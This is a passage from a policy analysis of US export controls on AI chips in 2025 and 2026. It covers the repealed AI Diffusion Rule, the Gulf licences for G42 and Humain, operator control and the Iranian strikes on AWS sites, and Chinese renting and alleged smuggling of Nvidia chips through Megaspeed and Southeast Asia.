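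Defenders of the rule replied that Huawei had very few chips to sell abroad. American controls on chip-making equipment restricted what Chinese factories could produce, and Chinese customers wanted all of it. A company that placed a large order with Huawei could also lose access to Nvidia's chips, because to become a validated end user it had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips from D:5 countries.

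The figures for 2025 support the defenders. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Huawei's best AI chip at the time, the 910C, was roughly four fifths as fast as an H100, so even 200,000 of them would have equalled only about 160,000 H100s. The January rule would have let two national validated end users in a single country install a combined 200,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

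Kessler had an interest in a low figure, since it suggested that the controls were working. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which implies a higher 2025 figure than Kessler's. But 600,000 910Cs would provide only as much computing power as about 480,000 H100s. Huawei's planned 2026 output of its main AI chip would therefore not have replaced the equivalent of 670,000 H100s that China may already have been renting, let alone supplied the Gulf or India.

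There were small signs of the demand that the companies had predicted. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei could have filled an order of that size, but probably not one of 50,000. The production figures are less reassuring about the long term, because Huawei's output was growing quickly and a government planning a data centre for 2030 has to guess what will be on sale by then. On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, though, the United States could have imposed strict security conditions without losing many large buyers to China. It is harder to judge how far it could also have limited quantities, since a buyer short of American chips might have waited or rented them somewhere else.

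Companies were due to begin complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to repeal it. The agency said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. On the same day, it warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

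After the announcement, the worldwide limits no longer applied in practice. Buyers in Poland and India could again order AI chips without a licence. The UAE remained subject to the 2023 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went back to setting terms one licence at a time, including for the chips it allowed Microsoft to send there in September 2025. In June 2026 BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* still listed the information that applicants had to provide to have data centres approved in advance.

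## May 2025 to June 2026: American operators in the Gulf

BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule the same week President Trump toured the Gulf. On 15 May 2025, in Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it on ten square miles, starting with one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" would have access to the computing power. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work together on know-your-customer checks.

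The announcement is inconsistent about who would run the campus. According to the main text, G42 would build it and several US companies would operate it "in partnership". A few paragraphs later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promises that "American companies will operate the data centers". The difference matters because a company operating the campus in partnership may have to share the administrator accounts, while a sole operator does not.

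Lennart Heim, by then at the think tank RAND, estimated that five gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or two kilowatts for each chip. The official announcement gave no number of chips. Freifeld, citing two anonymous sources, reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them each year, and the other 400,000 would go to US companies with large AI businesses, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

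These were much larger quantities than the Biden administration had planned to allow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, counted one Nvidia GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. By that measure, G42's share alone would have equalled about 750,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The January rule would have allowed an approved Emirati company 320,000 by then, under conditions published in the Federal Register. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. They thought about 400,000 H100s over two years would be too many, because that would put Gulf companies on course to have data centres as large as the leading American ones, and G42's planned share exceeded that number.

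### Approved operators and countable racks

Lutnick soon wrote on X that any advanced data centre "in the UAE or abroad" would get authorisation only if it worked with operators and cloud providers that the US government had approved. His examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*.

BIS could enforce this in the UAE because exporters still needed a licence to ship AI chips there, and BIS could refuse it. It could not do the same for a data centre in Poland or India, where exporters did not need a licence because BIS had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before anyone had to comply with it. Lutnick's six examples were all American, but his wording did not require an "approved" operator to be American, so G42 itself might qualify.

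David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that diversion was an easy problem to solve. He said that nobody could smuggle AI chips in a briefcase like diamonds. They came in racks eight feet tall that weighed two tons, PC Gamer quoted him as saying, and an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* (Combs 2025) reported that he compared the machines to mainframe computers in July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made much the same argument that August.

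For the newest hardware this is partly right. Nvidia's standard rack for the GB300 holds 72 chips, so 35,000 of them would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. But each rack has 18 trays of four chips that technicians slide out for repairs, so the inspector would also have to look inside and compare serial numbers. H100s usually come in separate servers of eight, which are easier to move.

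The weight of the servers may not deter a determined smuggler either. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with trying to divert AI chips to China. Prosecutors alleged that the scheme had sent "massive quantities of servers" there (The National, 2026). These are allegations, but the prosecutors evidently thought that such bulky hardware could be smuggled.

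In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) welcomed the Gulf deals and thought diversion unlikely, since American companies would use most of the chips. They still wanted unannounced inspections. They also warned that somebody might rent the chips for harmful purposes, which counting racks would not reveal, and that checks on customers can fail. They cited TSMC, which had made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders placed by another company, Sophgo.

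### The licences and their unpublished terms

The chips arrived slowly, and Microsoft was the first company to obtain a licence from the new administration, in September 2025. The licence let it ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s, to the UAE. This brought its permitted total there to the equivalent of roughly 26,000 H100s. Microsoft wrote that the licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not list them. According to Middle East Eye, Nvidia then received a licence to ship chips worth billions of dollars to the UAE, where OpenAI was to operate a large data centre.

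Both approvals fitted the plan for American operators, but the next ones are harder to reconcile with it. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as the GB200 did, each company could buy the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s, more than three times Microsoft's total in the UAE. The department did not say that either company had to bring in an American operator. It may have approved G42 and Humain as operators, or included the requirement in terms it did not publish.

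The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes those terms only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance, which suggests that the parties were still settling some details after the announcement. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) later reported that the terms of the licences included limits on remote access from China.

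It remains unclear whether they also limited training, as the January rule would have done for runs above 10^26 operations. G42 or Humain could complete a run of that size in about 33 days with 35,000 GB300s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

G42's licence covered only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the draft deal, and by early July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size. Just Security attributes the delay to several concerns inside the US government, including G42's reported ties to Huawei. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back approval while it pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The Just Security article notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle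 East envoy. Outsiders who cannot read the terms can hardly judge how much security counted in the decision.

The two governments had not finished setting up their own supervision either. Eight months after the presidents announced their joint commitments, *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) described "ongoing efforts" to create working groups to monitor them. Hussain proposed writing chip trackers into the agreement and tying the size of each shipment to the UAE's compliance so far.

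In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued for publishing the conditions, mainly for commercial reasons. Chipmakers and data centre companies would know what they had to build before they invested, and every partner would follow the same standards for guarding sites, securing networks and keeping technology from restricted countries. Soliman also wanted a fixed timetable from approval to delivery, because AI chips lose value while paperwork delays them.

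The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to keep the layout of a particular building secret, but not the security standard it has to meet. BIS had published its January 2025 requirements in detail, including those for windows and guards' response times. If the terms were public, a rival, a journalist or a member of Congress could also notice when somebody broke them, a benefit that Soliman did not stress.

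### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

When G42 received its licence, it announced that a system called the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) would govern how it used the chips. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release published by AAP, described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. That wording does not make clear who approved what, and the Commerce Department's announcement did not mention the RTE.

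In a later statement, G42 described the RTE as a secure computing framework that it had developed under the guidance of both governments. It has four main parts:

- physical and electronic access controls
- screening of staff, with strict rules on who may do what
- continuous monitoring and logging
- separation of the regulated machines, to keep their use within the licence

G42 wrote that these controls follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency. That is a much vaguer commitment than meeting FedRAMP High, the standard in the January 2025 rule, which lists the measures from the catalogue that a company must have in place.

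In the rest of the statement, G42 says it plans to verify where each chip is and who physically controls it, and to provide a continuous view of the chips' deployment and authorised use. It also plans "token-level" cryptographic tracking of the work on its clusters. A token is usually a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes, so this might mean a tamper-proof record of how much the models produce. Such a record would help an auditor find unexplained use, but it would not by itself identify the person behind an account.

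G42 does not say who holds the highest administrator accounts, or whether anyone outside the company can close a customer's account or shut down a cluster. By its own account, G42 runs the RTE and reports on it. BIS can punish false reports and refuse further chip exports, but it would have to ask G42 to cut off a particular customer's access immediately.

### What an American operator controls

An American operator would answer to US courts, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered a real gain. They suggested that the administration steer large shipments to American companies' joint ventures or subsidiaries, because officials would worry less about diversion if a US company was "ultimately on the hook". War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) goes further and treats administrator privileges, access to models and the location of data as policy tools that can be audited or revoked,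 though some of these tools work much better than others.

**Account control** is the operator's fastest way to intervene. Its administrators can suspend a tenant within minutes from an office in Seattle, and they keep the logs an investigator would want.

The operator can likewise hold the encryption keys outside the host country, so that anyone who steals a disk gets only scrambled data. The protection is weaker while a model is running, unless the chip can encrypt its memory. The keys also protect only the data stored on the machines, so someone who seizes the chips can still erase everything and install new software.

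The operator can refuse a name on a customer list or report it to BIS. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cautioned that US companies have limited visibility into how their customers use the chips. An American operator will not necessarily be better than an Emirati one at identifying the customer behind a reseller or shell company, but it has more to lose in the United States if it doesn't try.

An operator or Nvidia can withhold **software updates**, including security fixes and new drivers, but this takes effect slowly. The chips keep running without the updates, though they become easier to attack and may not support the newest programs.

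**Shutdown** is quick while the network connection lasts, because servers usually contain a small separate computer that lets an administrator turn them off remotely. If the host government cuts the cable first, the shutdown command can't reach them. An operator can guard against this by requiring the machines to renew their authorization every day with a server in the United States, so that they also stop if the cable is cut. G42's description of the RTE doesn't include any such requirement.

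In principle, the US government could use operators in this way far beyond the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, and those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. The estimate is rough, because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator and the dataset also counts companies that only provide cloud services. Richardson and colleagues stress that a government with a legal claim over a data centre does not necessarily control it. The United States can claim authority over a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi because the company is American, and the UAE can claim it because the building is on its territory. Which claim prevails depends on who can enforce it and on what the company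 decides to do.

### What the landlord and the host state keep

G42 is very often the landlord in the UAE. Its subsidiary Khazna rents buildings with power and cooling to companies that bring their own machines, and it runs 29 data centres in the country, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. G42 is also building Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, for OpenAI.

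The host state decides who may live and work in the country. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff of 40 nationalities in the UAE, and nearly 100 of the employees are engineers. Some repairs require people in the building, and the government can cancel a foreign technician's visa. It can also pressure local staff when their employer refuses an order, even if the keys are in another country.

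| What happens | What the American operator can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities demand a customer's data | Refuse, and keep the keys abroad | Shield its local staff from the consequences |
| The landlord locks the doors or cuts the power | Move customers to another site, if it has copies of their data | Start the machines again |
| The lease on G42's chips ends | Delete its data and close its accounts | Take the chips away |
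| The state seizes the site | Destroy the keys and wipe the machines while the connection lasts | Prevent the new holder from reusing the chips |
| Washington orders a shutdown | Stop the service | Bring home chips that it doesn't own |

Microsoft expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centres in the UAE by the end of 2025, and a government that wanted the chips Microsoft owns there would have to expropriate an American company. But "American-operated" could also describe a site where G42 owns everything and US companies rent their part. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raised this possibility soon after the deals and warned that US officials might fear that a single national project would take over all the campus's chips. If G42 owned the chips, it could wait for the leases to run out instead of seizing them, and American control would then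 depend on the terms of G42's own licence.

The UAE has good reasons not to seize an American site. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that nationalising data centres and combining them would not be straightforward, and that the UAE would get no more chips afterwards. They estimated that an AI chip is useful for three to five years and considered the threat to cut off future licences Washington's strongest tool.

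That threat works best on a customer who is still waiting for most of the order. G42 had received a first batch and was still expecting hundreds of thousands of chips, so it had a strong reason to comply. If it had received its full share at once, it could have run the chips for years before needing more. The slow licensing that frustrated Emirati leaders therefore also preserved American leverage, until the United States lifted the licence requirement for the UAE in July 2026.

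Lawyers have suggested a "data embassy", in which the host state agrees that US law governs the data in a particular building. This would settle which court should hear a dispute, but it would still be a promise by the host, which would control the roads, power lines and police outside.

### The war

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides each region into zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power supply, so that one accident does not stop the whole region. Two of the three zones in the UAE region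 went offline, and banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working.

Amazon's status updates from that day show how little its software controls could do. At about 4:30 in the afternoon, objects struck one of the Emirati sites and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators. Five hours later, Amazon was "still awaiting permission" to turn it back on, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The firefighters were doing their job, and nothing suggests that the UAE wanted Amazon's data. But although Amazon had all the accounts, it could not run any servers in the building until a local authority agreed.

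The physical damage turned out to be a bigger problem than the permission. The strikes had damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the fire-fighting did further harm. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore the data stored only in one Emirati zone, and that its Bahrain region was effectively out of service. Most customers had by then moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon's worldwide network made that possible. Such a network is an advantage of a large American operator, but it helps customers more than it helps anyone keep control of the chips in the damaged building. An inspector counting racks would also have a harder job there, because they would have to match burnt servers to serial numbers to make sure that none had left before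 or after the fire.

These were ordinary cloud data centres that had opened in 2019 and 2022, not part of the new AI campus, so the strikes do not directly test the licence conditions. They do test the operator policy's assumption that an American company makes a foreign site safer. An American operator brings a site under US law, but it also gives America's enemies a reason to attack it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the military does use Amazon's cloud, among other things to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work.

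Data centres are hard to defend against air attack. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground, while the cooling units and generators stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker can take a site offline by knocking out some of the chillers, without touching the servers. Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that companies investing heavily in the Gulf might need missile defence. Normally only a government can provide that, so operators would also depend on the host government or Washington for protection.

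The Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, and in July Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Satellite pictures suggested construction in Abu Dhabi was going ahead. A Just Security article nevertheless calculated that the war could cancel the Gulf's cost advantage. It assumed a six-month delay, ten per cent higher costs for everything except the computing equipment, and a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment. On those fairly cautious assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

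American companies can respond by building in the United States. Amazon announced a third campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it gave up on the Emirati data, though it has also said it will replace what it lost in the Gulf. But if enough other American companies stay out of the Gulf, the 400,000 chips a year meant for American companies may never reach Abu Dhabi, and G42 could run most of the chips that do.

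## 2023 to 2026: how Chinese companies used American chips abroad

Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Abu Dhabi, so the US government could bargain over who would run the data centres there. They generally needed no licence for Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan in these years, so BIS had no licence to attach conditions to. Chinese companies rented American chips in all three countries, which was lawful as long as someone else really owned the chips, because BIS did not treat renting as an export.

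Most of the evidence comes from journalists. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported several deals in 2025 and 2026, while Bloomberg and Reuters examined customs data, loan filings and internal company records. Most of the chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300.

| Chinese tenant | Chips | Route | Kind of evidence | Lawful at the time? |
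|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells | An Indonesian telecoms company bought them for a site in Jakarta | Press reporting | Apparently yes |
| An unnamed company | About 300 servers | Engineers flew training data to a Malaysian data centre | Press reporting | Apparently yes |
| Tencent | Much of a cluster of 15,000 Blackwells | Datasection's site in Osaka, through an intermediary | Press reporting | Apparently yes |
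| ByteDance | About 36,000 Blackwells, planned | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | Press reporting | Apparently yes |
| Alibaba, through its unit Apex | Probably tens of thousands of Blackwells | Megaspeed, with projects in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | Company registers, customs data, internal records | Renting, yes; Megaspeed's purchases depend on who controlled it |

### A local buyer and a Chinese tenant

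INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, is the simplest case. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a Californian server maker, had sold 32 Nvidia racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for 2,304 in total. Indosat put the racks in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech to use. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

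Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for the Chinese military. Aivres could still sell to Indosat, which could still rent to INF Tech.

If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, INF Tech's cluster was equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, it would need almost 17 months for a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. That is far too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading American models, but the cluster was adequate for training smaller ones.

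The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China.

Carrying the data by hand was partly for convenience, since uploading so much would have taken a long time. It also avoided a large transfer from China that a network operator might have noticed. The employer reportedly rented through a Malaysian company with local directors, so the name on the contract did not identify it. Counting the servers would not have exposed the arrangement either, because all 300 were where they were supposed to be.

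Tencent's case involved Japan, one of America's closest partners. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, was using much of a 15,000-chip cluster in Osaka through an intermediary. The cluster's owner was Datasection, a Japanese company that had previously worked in marketing data. The cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 78 days, on the same assumptions as before. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made a Japanese buyer promise not to rent out its chips for a Chinese company's run of that size, but BIS never enforced the rule.

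ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, made the largest of these plans. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The same training run would take about a month on a cluster that size. ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for research outside China and for customers worldwide. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

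G42 and Humain needed US approval to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, but a Chinese company could rent about as many chips in Malaysia without any US approval.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's deposits

Much more is known about Megaspeed, a Singapore "neocloud", or company that mainly rents out AI chips. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. In March 2023 it took its present name, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed. That November a newly created Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of Megaspeed's creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to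 Alice Huang* (2026).

Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). The imports amounted to 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records reported in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Much of the money for these purchases seems to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company.

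Alibaba set up a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and on 18 June it paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts from corporate and customs records in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Neoclouds normally want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit.

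In May 2026 the short-seller Culper Research suggested that Alibaba itself had paid for many of Megaspeed's chips, using Apex to pass on billions of dollars. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed this. But Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found in company registers that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had pledged equipment to Apex as security. The agreement had the same date as the June payment and was still active in November 2026.

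The two readings are similar, because a deposit that pays for the chips is a form of finance, whatever the parties call it. The legal question is who owned and controlled the chips afterwards. If Megaspeed did, and its headquarters and ultimate parent were outside China, it could buy them without a licence and rent them to Alibaba. If Megaspeed was actually a Chinese company, or was buying for one, the October 2023 rule would have required a licence. Apex has a Chinese parent, so it would probably also have needed a US licence to take the chips under the pledge if Speedmatrix had defaulted.

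Reuters later reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

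Both entries work out at about $3.45 million a system. Indosat paid roughly $3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks, so these were probably racks of the same kind. In that case:

(615 + 440) × 72 ≈ 76,000 chips

That would equal about 190,000 H100s for one Chinese customer of one provider. The figure is an estimate of what Apex agreed to rent, and some of the machines may not have arrived.

The $13.3 billion is a poor guide to how many chips Megaspeed had. It includes loans and deposits as well as equipment, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) mentions roughly $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The $8.7 billion difference between the $13.3 billion and the $4.6 billion of known imports is therefore not a measure of missing hardware.

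The records show how strong Chinese demand was and how far ahead customers were planning. Apex had agreed to take computing capacity through 2028, and other entries covered projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed also ordered $804 million of GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia. But the internal records do not name the final users of the computing power or show whether anyone in China logged in. They also contain no sign of hardware reaching China.

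### What US officials suspected, and what they did

US officials suspected Megaspeed of diversion, a much more serious matter than renting to Alibaba. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

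Megaspeed came under suspicion partly because it had imported more chips than appeared to be in use. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could installation delays or double counting. A rack can wait months for a building with enough power, and a server that passes through Malaysia on its way to Indonesia might appear in both countries' customs data. Thairath Online noted that Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. Matching serial numbers to machines would resolve much of the uncertainty. Megaspeed announced a "comprehensive census" of its chips in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), but a law firm hired by Megaspeed will lead it.

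Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but they warned her for playing down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore also barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said "there was no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

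BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List for 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Then, in November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him 11 days later. The scandal gave members of Congress and rival officials a reason to ask what Commerce had been doing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other departments had pushed for the listing while "Commerce had the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump said the delay was because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had been careful not to upset China.

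BIS listed Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" that they were, or could become, involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake, said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to fight the listing.

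Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that the listing would even stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to cover chips made abroad. BIS officials replied that the general rules on advanced chips already covered chips made abroad. That seems right on the face of it, given how widely the foreign direct product rule applies.

The listing's licence requirement also covers only items subject to the EAR, and on BIS's 2009 reasoning a rented service is not such an item. So the listing alone would not have stopped Apex from renting chips from a different provider, although BIS warns companies to be cautious about any dealings with a listed firm. The remote access rule BIS had announced a week earlier was aimed at such rentals.

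Nvidia could stop its own sales within weeks of the government's first request for records, while the Commerce Department took two years to go from opening an investigation to a blacklisting. Neither step affected the chips that Megaspeed already had.

### Chips that did reach China

A few days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One of them, Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Bloomberg identified the rack from a serial number in loan paperwork and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The second firm had described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed money in late 2025.

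If the paperwork is accurate, the equipment was diverted to China, which has always been illegal for such chips without a US licence. That would also weaken the argument, popular in the White House in 2025, that racks weighing well over a ton are too big to smuggle. But nobody has shown publicly how the equipment reached Shanghai, or that it passed through Megaspeed. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". One rack contains 72 chips, and Megaspeed imported 136,000, so even a proven link would be little evidence of where most of them went.

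Other investigations involve larger quantities of chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) links the US prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder to a Bangkok company that was central to Thailand's national AI effort. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, US officials suspect the company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, with Alibaba among several final customers. The court papers did not name the company, and the allegations in the indictment are unproven.

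A Singapore fraud case from early 2025 involved servers that suppliers had sent on to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported that the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said he did not know whether the servers had stayed there. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that Taiwan, in a wider action against alleged chip smugglers, detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 on suspicion of falsifying documents.

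After the Shanghai report, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments to Southeast Asia, according to the Japanese site TechnoEdge (2026). Such a halt also affects customers who did nothing wrong, but the seller can impose it without waiting for a court or a host government.

### More rented than smuggled?

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other public evidence, which left much unknown.

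A few months later, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cited experts who thought smugglers had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips. This fits the CNAS range but may not be independent of it, since the few people who estimate chip smuggling read each other's work.

For renting, the largest figure is the one that IAPS discussed, the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. It is a statement about what China *could* be renting, not a count. The individual cases offer a rough check on it:

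| What the figure covers | Chips | Approximate H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS) | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 | Not converted |
| Megaspeed's imports, June 2024 to November 2025 | 136,000 | 240,000 |
| ByteDance's plan with Aolani | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Datasection's Osaka cluster | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,300 | 5,800 |
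| The Malaysian servers | 2,400, if eight per server | 2,400 |
| All Chinese renting abroad (IAPS) | Not given | 670,000 |

The Megaspeed figure assumes that half its chips were Blackwells, worth 2.5 H100s each, and that the rest were roughly as fast as an H100. The five known cases then add up to about 375,000 H100s, a little more than half of the IAPS figure. This sum overstates some cases, because ByteDance's chips were only planned, Tencent did not have the whole Osaka cluster, and Megaspeed may have had customers outside China or chips that it never switched on. But there are surely other cases, so the IAPS figure of 670,000 looks high but not absurd.

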